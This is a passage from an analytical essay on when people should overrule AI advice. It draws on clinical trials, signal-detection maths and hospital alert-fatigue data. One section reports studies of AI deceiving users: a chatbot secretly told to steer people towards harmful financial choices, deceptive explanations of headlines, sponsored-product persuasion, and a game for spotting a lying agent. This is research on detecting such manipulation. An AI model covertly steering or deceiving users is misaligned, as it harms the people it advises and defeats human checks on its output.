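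This fits the position of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the habit of treating existing professions and institutions as fixed, with technology having to fit around them. In medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials delay new drugs, and want to know how to make testing faster.

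If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AI advice will become indispensable only as organisations rearrange themselves around it. That would give a ministry or company time to build up track records and decide who checks what, although their argument is not specifically about leaders and their advisers. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Much of what executives decide is open-ended, and track records are hardest to compile for such decisions.

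Having time to adapt doesn't help if organisations adapt in the wrong direction. Penda changed its officers' behaviour within weeks, and it measured and praised them for clearing red alerts. The physicians found no serious treatment error in about a third of the visits where officers had left a red treatment alert uncleared, so some of those officers were probably right to ignore it. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the officers with the tool left no red alerts uncleared. That could reflect excellent practice or simple deference to the tool, and the rate Penda tracked can't be used to distinguish between them.

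### Formulas against experts

The case against overruling machines is older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty studies. They compared how well trained professionals and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would do well in training. In almost all of the studies, the rules did at least as well as the professionals.

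*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the professionals were substantially better in 6–16%. More experienced professionals did not close the gap, and professionals seemed to fall further behind when they interviewed the person concerned. Mechanical methods probably do better partly because a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas people's answers vary with their mood, the order of the cases and which details are vivid.

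Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg, so it would be foolish to stick with the formula. Defenders of formulas accept the example but think people find such exceptions far too often. Overriding a machine improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the machine when the two disagree, and a person who is less accurate overall needs a special reason to think that is true of the case at hand.

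Meehl and Grove compared people with formulas but did not test people who could see a formula's answer. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

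This pattern is awkward for anyone who wants a human to have the final say on everything, since AI systems overtake people on more tasks every year. But the average warrants some caution, because the experiments mostly used older, simpler systems and, as Margondai and colleagues point out, their results varied enormously.

### Doctors with a better diagnostician at hand

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so most physicians would have done better by copying its answers. That score was a secondary result, however, and the researchers wrote its prompts themselves, so some physicians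 may simply have asked less useful questions.

Later trials have had more favorable results for physicians working with AI, as Bokov and colleagues describe. In 2025, Goh's group reported that physicians with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions than physicians without it, though they took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its output before or after giving their own opinion. Two meta-analyses from 2026 also find that doctors with language models do better on average than those without them on several measures of diagnosis, but the effects vary and the risk of bias is substantial. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the two trials.

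In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians from 98 hospitals and other institutions to plan treatment for complicated cases, and scored the plans against requirements set by a panel of senior specialists. Physicians averaged 53 out of 100 unaided, 61 with a reference tool and 66 with an AI system. The system's own plans were shorter and scored 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help.

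Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system. Plans also score higher when they mention what the panel thought relevant, so a physician who considered a risk and dismissed it without writing it down would lose points. Even so, physicians who had the system's help left out much of what was in its own plans.

Agweyu and colleagues provide rare evidence of how clinicians use AI advice while treating patients. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly or entirely departed from it in 805. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases.

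Given those totals, the panel can have approved at most 284 of the 805 departures, or 35%. If it approved every decision to follow the advice in full, it approved only 89 departures, or 11%. In the experts' view, then, officers who departed from the advice usually lacked a good reason. But the experts worked from records, and an officer may have known that a patient could not afford a test. The trial also found no clear difference in treatment failure, so it doesn't show that these decisions harmed anyone.

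Toma and Yusupov reject the conclusion that doctors should defer to AI. They argue that a model trained on a whole population can estimate one patient's risk but cannot supply the certainty that a diagnosis often demands, so doctors have to supply it with clinical judgment. But a doctor's judgment also comes from previous patients, and wanting certainty doesn't make a guess more accurate than a probability. Their argument is stronger when a patient differs from the people in the training data. They cite X-ray programs that failed badly on children's wrists because growing bones look different. A doctor who knows about that weakness and is treating a child has a reason to overrule the program, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

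### Good, but not good enough

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) focuses on systems that are neither obviously unreliable nor clearly better than people. People watch an unreliable system closely. As it improves, they become complacent, rely on it too much or lose the confidence to contradict it, even though it still makes mistakes they could have caught. The paper concludes that, except in special circumstances, organisations should not use algorithms for high-stakes decisions unless the algorithms are significantly better than people at the task.

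The earlier calculation about a reviewer with too little reason to check gave a similar result. The organisation was worse off with a mediocre system than with no AI, but better off with an excellent one. Complacency does less harm with an excellent system because there are fewer mistakes to miss.

This gives people who would stop overruling AI a reason to be selective. They can argue that human review is a poor safeguard when a system is mediocre and mostly adds errors when it is excellent, so the sensible choice is between keeping the machine out and letting it decide. Zerilli and colleagues themselves preferred a third arrangement, in which very capable systems handle the parts of the work they do best and people handle the rest. Toma and Yusupov warn that if machines take the routine cases, doctors will be left with only the hardest ones and may lose the expertise they need for them.

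Any such rule depends on knowing how good the system is at the task. A system may be excellent at reading adult X-rays and poor at reading children's, and an average over both would hide the difference. Average accuracy also gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a fatal one, so a principal might reasonably keep a veto to prevent rare disasters even if using it lowered average accuracy.

### Choices of purpose inside a recommendation

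All these comparisons assume agreement on what counts as a right answer. Meehl's studies could score parole predictions because a prisoner either breaks parole or does not, but past cases cannot settle how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. The main objection to giving up the power to overrule AI is that its recommendations usually settle what the goal should be as well as what the facts are.

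In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, for example, a 68-year-old patient who already needed continuous oxygen appeared to have a recurrence of lung cancer. Radiotherapy might control the tumour but could permanently damage the patient's remaining lung function. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, kept more intensive treatment as a conditional option, and listed palliative care as a fallback. Even if each treatment's outcome could be forecast perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much breathlessness the extra time was worth. A doctor who overruled the system because the patient dreaded being unable to breathe would not be making a factual error, but a study that scored plans against the system's ranking would count the decision as one.

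Such choices can also be built into settings that look technical. When Penda decided which problems deserved a red alert, it kept red alerts for missing vital signs but relaxed the standard for missing details of a patient's history, because meeting it would have required too drastic a change in how the clinics worked. That was probably sensible, but it was a decision about how much thoroughness to give up to keep the working day manageable.

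Defenders of deference agree that people should choose the purposes, but argue, with good reason, that overriding the system is a clumsy way to do it. Two doctors with the same patient may weigh breathlessness differently, and either may use the patient's wishes to excuse a mistaken hunch about the tumour. When the American judges in Green's survey overrode risk scores to detain people, nobody could easily tell whether they were applying a different standard or misjudging the danger. Stating the priorities first and having the system apply them would be more consistent and easier to criticise. A doctor could ask what the patient fears most before running the system, and a finance minister could decide how to weigh depositors against taxpayers before any bank fails.

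The reply works best where people know their priorities in advance, but often they don't. Patients may discover what they care about only when they see the options, and a crisis can force a trade-off that nobody anticipated. Even when priorities are stated, someone still has to check that the system applied them, which again takes verification capacity. A hospital that stopped overruling its AI on diagnoses would still need doctors who could tell when a recommendation depended on a choice of purpose, and who could send it back with a different purpose.

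## Whether people can tell bad AI advice from good

Supporters and critics of giving humans the final say disagree largely about how often a person who contradicts an AI system is right to do so. Researchers can measure this by finding out what someone would answer alone, showing them the system's answer, and seeing what they do when the two differ. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, brought together ten such datasets and worked out how a person's treatment of advice affects the accuracy of the final decision.

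### Advice-taking as signal detection

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, where an operator could miss a real aircraft or report one that was not there. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice, treating correct advice as the signal to detect. The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct advice that a person follows, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of incorrect advice they follow. Both rates count only advice that contradicts the person's own answer, because otherwise there is nothing to decide.

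The two rates give the same d′ as before, now written in terms of advice followed, along with a measure of response bias, c:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Response bias is positive for people who tend to stick to their own view and negative for people who tend to give way.

Suppose each decision has two possible answers. A person working alone is right with probability p_H, and the AI with probability p_AI. With the AI's advice, the person is right with probability

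p_H p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H)p_AI HR.

The first term covers decisions where the person and the AI are both right and the person keeps the shared answer. The second covers decisions where only the person is right, and the person rejects the AI's advice. The third covers decisions where only the AI is right, and the person takes its advice.

The formula assumes that people never change their answer when the AI agrees with it. It also assumes that human and AI errors are independent, so a person is as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when it is right. In practice, some cases are hard for both people and AI, which makes human review less useful than the formula implies.

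### When a human final say beats the AI alone

An AI system working alone is right with probability p_AI. Subtracting this from the person's accuracy with advice leaves one gain and one loss, so a human final say beats the AI alone only if

p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) > (1 − p_H)p_AI(1 − HR).

On the left are the AI's errors that the person stops, and on the right are the correct answers that the person throws away.

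If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI system is right 95% of the time, then in 1,000 decisions there will be 35 where only the person is right and 285 where only the AI is right. If the person rejects 80% of the 35 bad recommendations, they prevent 28 errors. But if they also reject more than 28 of the 285 good ones, or about 10%, they will make more errors than the AI would alone.

That takes a d′ of about 2.1. A person with that d′ who saw one good and one bad recommendation side by side would pick the good one about 93% of the time. The table shows how the limit changes with the accuracy of the AI and the person, if the person always rejects 80% of bad opposing advice.

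| AI's accuracy | Most good opposing advice a person right 70% of the time may reject | Most a person right 90% of the time may reject |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | no limit |
| 90% | 21% | 80% |
| 95% | 10% | 38% |
| 99% | 2% | 7% |

Put more simply, the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's odds give how many times more often the person must reject bad opposing advice than good. In the example, the AI's odds are 19 to 1 and the person's are 7 to 3, so the ratio is 8.1. For Microsoft's diagnostic system and the physicians with reference materials, the ratio on very hard cases is 8.7.

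The rule explains why pairing an AI with a less accurate person usually gives worse results than the AI alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues found and as an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argued, according to Medical Economics. It also shows that the pair can avoid this if the person can recognise the few cases where the AI is wrong.

### What people did when the AI disagreed with them

Berger and colleagues' ten datasets contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Some were dermatologists looking at skin lesions or doctors classifying growths in colonoscopy videos. Others were members of the public, who tried to spot deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews or to predict whether an offender would be rearrested.

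People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own in 80% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. Ignoring the AI completely would have raised the second figure to 100%, so that figure alone is not evidence that people could spot bad advice. Together the two figures give a d′ of only about 0.43, enough to pick the good recommendation from a pair of one good and one bad about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Response bias was about 0.63, a strong lean towards their own opinions.

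A person who treated advice this way in the worked example would be right 79% of the time, 9 points better than working alone but 16 points worse than the AI. In 1,000 decisions they would stop 28 of the AI's errors and introduce 188 of their own, so giving them the final say would be worthwhile only if the errors they stopped did, on average, at least 6.7 times as much harm as the ones they introduced. A veto reserved for rare disasters might still meet that condition.

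The AI systems in the datasets were much weaker than the one in the example, with an average accuracy of 77%. By Berger and colleagues' averages, people would have been right about 69% of the time alone and about 74% with advice. Even with these weaker systems, letting people make the final decision was slightly less accurate on average than following the AI alone.

The remedy would have depended on the task. People judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and their AI 87%, so they could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. People judging whether book reviews were positive or negative were right 88% of the time, slightly more often than their AI, and already responded to advice almost neutrally. They would have benefited from getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes, but not much from trusting it more. Berger and colleagues also found no systematic difference in how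 strong and weak performers treated advice, although weak performers had more reason to accept it.

These averages are a rough guide to current AI. Most of the systems were simple classifiers, and the one language model was ChatGPT 3.5. In some experiments, one group worked with advice and another without it, so Berger and colleagues had to compare the groups to estimate how many people had changed their minds.

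The same averages cast doubt on the assumption of independent errors, because they imply that the person and the AI were both wrong in about 10% of cases, while independent errors would produce about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, a 2026 paper, gives a stronger example. In a randomised trial, pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without an AI system that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist using AI gave the same wrong diagnosis, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist was also wrong without it. The AI's advice could have turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in only the other 12.

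These pathologists could therefore have caught few of the AI's errors from their own knowledge. Shared errors like these make the break-even rule stricter. If the person in the worked example is right in only 30% of the cases where the AI is wrong, but has the same overall accuracy as before, they can reject less than 5% of good opposing advice before falling below break-even.

### Doctors who see wrong answers

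People in Berger and colleagues' data mostly trusted themselves too much, but Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found experts deferring to the advice they were given in a mammogram experiment published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and showed them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

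Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it made far more errors than real systems do, and that no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that bad suggestions can sway experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

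Bad advice from people may be just as harmful. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians human-written advice and labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians less accurate regardless of its label.

An AI system can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually high number of errors, but it suggests that readers treated the absence of a flag as advice.

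More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

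*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports a trial in which about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. Those who received flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Every participant had taken a training course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

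A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors make the same mistake without seeing the AI's suggestion. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI ran during every consultation but showed its suggestions on screen in only some of them.

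When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions agreed with it 56% of the time, and doctors who could not see them agreed 39% of the time. The 17-point difference is a better estimate than the 56% of how much the advice misled doctors, though it could be chance (p = 0.09). Across all consultations, the AI raised how often doctors included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three, from 62% to 75%. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

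### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by recording each doctor's answer before showing the AI's. They tested CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then revise their own.

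The physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where it was right and they were wrong. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. Within these totals, the results differed greatly between answers that seemed to have a supporting citation and answers that did not.

| Opposing advice | Good advice adopted | Bad advice resisted | d′ | c |
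|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets, average (Berger and colleagues) | 34% | 80% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| CORA, all answers | 64% | 65% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| CORA, no citation seemed to support the answer | 34% | 92% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| CORA, at least one citation seemed to support it | 77% | 35% | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| Needed to break even in the worked example | 90% | 80% | 2.1 | −0.23 |

Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. In signal detection terms, apparent support made physicians much more willing to accept CORA's advice. It may also have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, but the estimates of that ability (d′) are rough because there were so few cases.

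The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians judged that a citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But relying on citations gives the least protection against wrong answers that come with convincing evidence.

Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supporting citations to answers, and the physicians themselves rated whether the sources supported each answer. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read the sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the answer and the sources separately. The difference between 92% and 35% therefore can't be attributed entirely to the citations.

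The experiment's data can also be used to test the break-even rule without assuming that human and AI errors are independent. The physicians stopped 31 of CORA's errors but did not take its advice in 61 cases where it was right. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, about five percentage points more often than the physicians who used it. Human and AI errors again tended to coincide, since the physicians' first answers were wrong 48% of the time when CORA was wrong and 27% when it was right.

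If the physicians had switched to CORA's answer every time it differed from their own, they would have done better, even when CORA's answer had no supporting citation. In those uncited disagreements, CORA was right 50 times, the physicians' initial answers 25 times, and their final answers 40 times. They resisted bad advice very well in these cases, but they also rejected two-thirds of the good advice.

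### Whether explanations help

Developers often add explanations so that people can judge an answer by the reasoning behind it. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 experimental conditions with explanations, covering another 50,000 decisions, and found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The explanations also did not consistently make people more willing to accept advice.

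Explanations can make people more willing to follow good advice without helping them catch bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made somewhat better use of an AI's advice overall when it came with an explanation. But they overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading its results as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

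Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a difficult task in which people were right 37% of the time alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. After also reading its explanation, they were right 49% of the time but felt more confident. The AI was right about 76% of the time, and the researchers had told participants this.

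*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on the AI more when it explained its predictions, and much of the increase was on wrong predictions. The explanations seem to have done some harm, but this analysis was exploratory and overall accuracy hardly changed.

In a 2023 randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited by Bokov and colleagues, advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but that biased output greatly reduced the benefit. Getting the model to produce more reasoning did not solve the problem.

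The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists. Some had no AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7 points higher than those who saw a plain answer.

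Spitzer and colleagues say step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 80% of the time if it came first in a list of five, 30.4% if it came with reasoning and 30.6% if it was a plain answer. Reasoning was much safer than a list but no safer than a plain answer. The list may have looked complete enough to stop radiologists from considering anything else.

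Some of the benefit probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain answer. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. But GPT-4 made only a handful of errors in each format, so a few unusual cases could have strongly affected the figures for wrong advice.

Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when people can check it easily, but treats this as a hypothesis because no trial has tested it directly. A radiologist can look at the part of a mammogram that an AI system has marked, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard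 reading.

People who can't check an answer could say so and ask for help, but AI advice seems to discourage this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered questions they were free to leave undecided, with or without the option of consulting an AI. In some versions, they gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. People with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice was wrong. A confident wrong answer may be worse than no answer for a commander or minister who could have asked for more time.

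### Advice that is persuasive and misleading

An AI system that makes honest mistakes has no particular tendency to make them convincing, but one that has learned to win approval, or that follows instructions to promote something, may produce bad advice that looks just like good advice. People then accept more bad advice (false alarms) while accepting the same share of good advice (hits). If the person in the worked example rejects only 35% of bad opposing advice instead of 80%, the tolerable rate of rejecting good opposing advice is only about 4%.

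A track record gives less protection against such a system, which could be right 95% of the time and still make most of its errors where they benefit its developer. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but the radiologists could not have predicted the later errors from that record.

Language models could already argue persuasively for falsehoods several generations ago. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated whether news headlines were true before and after reading GPT-3's explanations. Deceptive explanations, which called true headlines false or false ones true, convinced people more than accurate explanations did.

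Newer models can also influence what people buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that people chose sponsored products between 22% and 61% of the time, depending on how the products were presented. By chance, they would have chosen them 20% of the time.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether people notice this kind of influence during a conversation. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to secretly steer each person towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions.

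Participants rated how true a related statement was, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those who received no warning moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's hidden aim. On average they still thought the chatbot had good intentions, and they became more confident in their beliefs.

Other participants saw warnings that named the chatbot's tactics, highlighted the relevant words and described the hidden aim the tactics might serve. Their beliefs moved only 3.3 points, although their confidence rose about as much. Even with these warnings, they continued the conversation without any resistance in 40% of their messages, challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%, and asked for sources or proof in about 1%.

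The shift of 15 points probably overstates how much such a chatbot would influence a typical official. Smith and colleagues chose statements that had produced large shifts in earlier research, and participants picked from topics they had relatively weak beliefs about. No group talked to an honest chatbot, so some of the shift may have come from ordinary conversation. But participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the warnings worked.

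A general warning that an AI may be lying seems to help much less. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) built an online game in which a player questions two AI agents about an incident such as a security breach. Players know that exactly one agent is allowed to deceive them, and must decide which to shut off. They chose correctly in 56.6% of 415 completed games, only slightly better than guessing.

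The deceptive agent tended to write shorter, more hesitant and less helpful answers than the honest one, and a simple rule based on these signs identified it 75.6% of the time. Players could therefore probably learn to do better, at least against this agent. A system that had learned to deceive people well might write long and helpful answers instead, and the rule would then mistake the honest agent for the deceptive one.

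The warnings in Smith and colleagues' experiment were specific because the software had access to the chatbot's plan, including the tactic it had chosen for each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model doing the same job hardly agreed with them at all. A decision-maker who sees only the advice faces the same difficulty, and would need someone with access to the system's instructions or inner workings to provide warnings as specific as the ones that worked.

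## What hospital alerts show about attention

Specific warnings protected people during a single conversation with a manipulative chatbot. Hospital doctors have received computer warnings every working day for decades, and the software has logged their responses. They overrode most of the warnings, often for good reasons. The logs show what happens to attention when an adviser is usually wrong, whereas good AI advice is usually right and causes a different problem.

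### How a medication alert works

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a hospital computer, the software compares the order with the patient's records. If it finds an allergy, a risky combination of drugs or an unusual dose, it displays a warning. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, and many systems ask for a reason for an override.

The rules behind these alerts are usually simple and take little account of the individual patient. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons why so many allergy alerts are irrelevant. The software checks families of related drugs, so a recorded reaction to codeine may trigger an alert for oxycodone. Allergy lists are also unreliable, partly because staff enter side effects such as nausea as allergies. In one small study of patients whose skin tests had ruled out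 a penicillin allergy, 55 came back to the hospital within a year, and staff put the allergy back on the records of 20 of them.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports 101,492 allergy alerts at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2023. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and 70% were for a drug the patient had already received. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts.

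### Override rates and what they hide

That rate is extreme, but doctors override most alerts in most hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) put the average override rate for drug interaction alerts at 79.8%.

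Researchers check whether overrides were mistakes by asking clinicians to review the patients' records and judge each decision against agreed criteria. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% in one study to 100% in another. For drug interactions alone, the range was 0% to 95%.

Different hospitals and criteria account for some of that spread, but the share can also vary greatly within a single study. The review includes a study of outpatient practices by Nanji and colleagues, with these results for six kinds of alert:

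| Kind of alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Hospital prefers another drug | 85% | 57% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but reviewers agreed with nearly all of the allergy overrides and very few of the kidney ones. A high override rate is therefore not evidence of either independent judgment or carelessness until someone checks whether the overrides were right.

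A high share of appropriate responses can mislead when most alerts are irrelevant. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and judged the doctors' response appropriate in 353 cases, or 92.4%. Only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient, and the doctors overrode 15 of those. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately to the 354 irrelevant alerts, one more than the doctors in the study got right overall.

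The doctors could still tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones fairly well. They heeded 46% of the relevant alerts and at most 4% of the irrelevant ones. This gives a d′ of at least 1.7, compared with an average of 0.43 in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Their response bias was about 1, a strong lean towards rejecting alerts. These figures are rough because Park and colleagues chose kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, and the reviewers frequently disagreed with one another. But the figures suggest the doctors missed alerts mainly because they had come to expect irrelevant ones.

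The harm from ignoring alerts is harder to determine. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts about drug interactions modestly changed what doctors prescribed. The odds of the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent were 14% lower with alerts, but the uncertainty range ran from 44% lower to 34% higher. On average, patients may lose little when doctors ignore these alerts. Individual mistakes can still be serious, and Masud and colleagues cite research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

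### Why doctors stop responding

*Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues) analysed 611,192 alerts from two Boston hospitals. Doctors overrode 83.3% of them in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, so the share they heeded fell by about a quarter. The override rate at one of the hospitals had been about 50% in 1995 and 80% in 2002, according to *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015).

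Doctors may have grown more tired of the alerts, but the mix of alerts also changed. Alerts about opioid painkillers, which often reflect side effects such as nausea, rose from 10,500 in 2004 to 55,048 in 2013, and doctors overrode these more often than most. Across all drugs, about half of the reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts were that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Doctors overrode 77.4% of first-time alerts and 89.7% of repeats, which may be sensible because a repeated alert rarely contains new information.

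In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of being busy. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders for things like vaccinations and tests, plus about 1,000 drug alerts.

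For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. For each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient, they were a further 10% less likely to accept one. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference. Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, probably because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a decline.

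If repetition alone wore people down, they should respond well to a new reminder at first and then less and less. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season may already have had the vaccine elsewhere. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another team's study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

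The New York study did not randomly assign reminders to clinicians, so those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. Its results still fit the idea that people learn to ignore a source that keeps giving them useless information, whether or not they are overworked.

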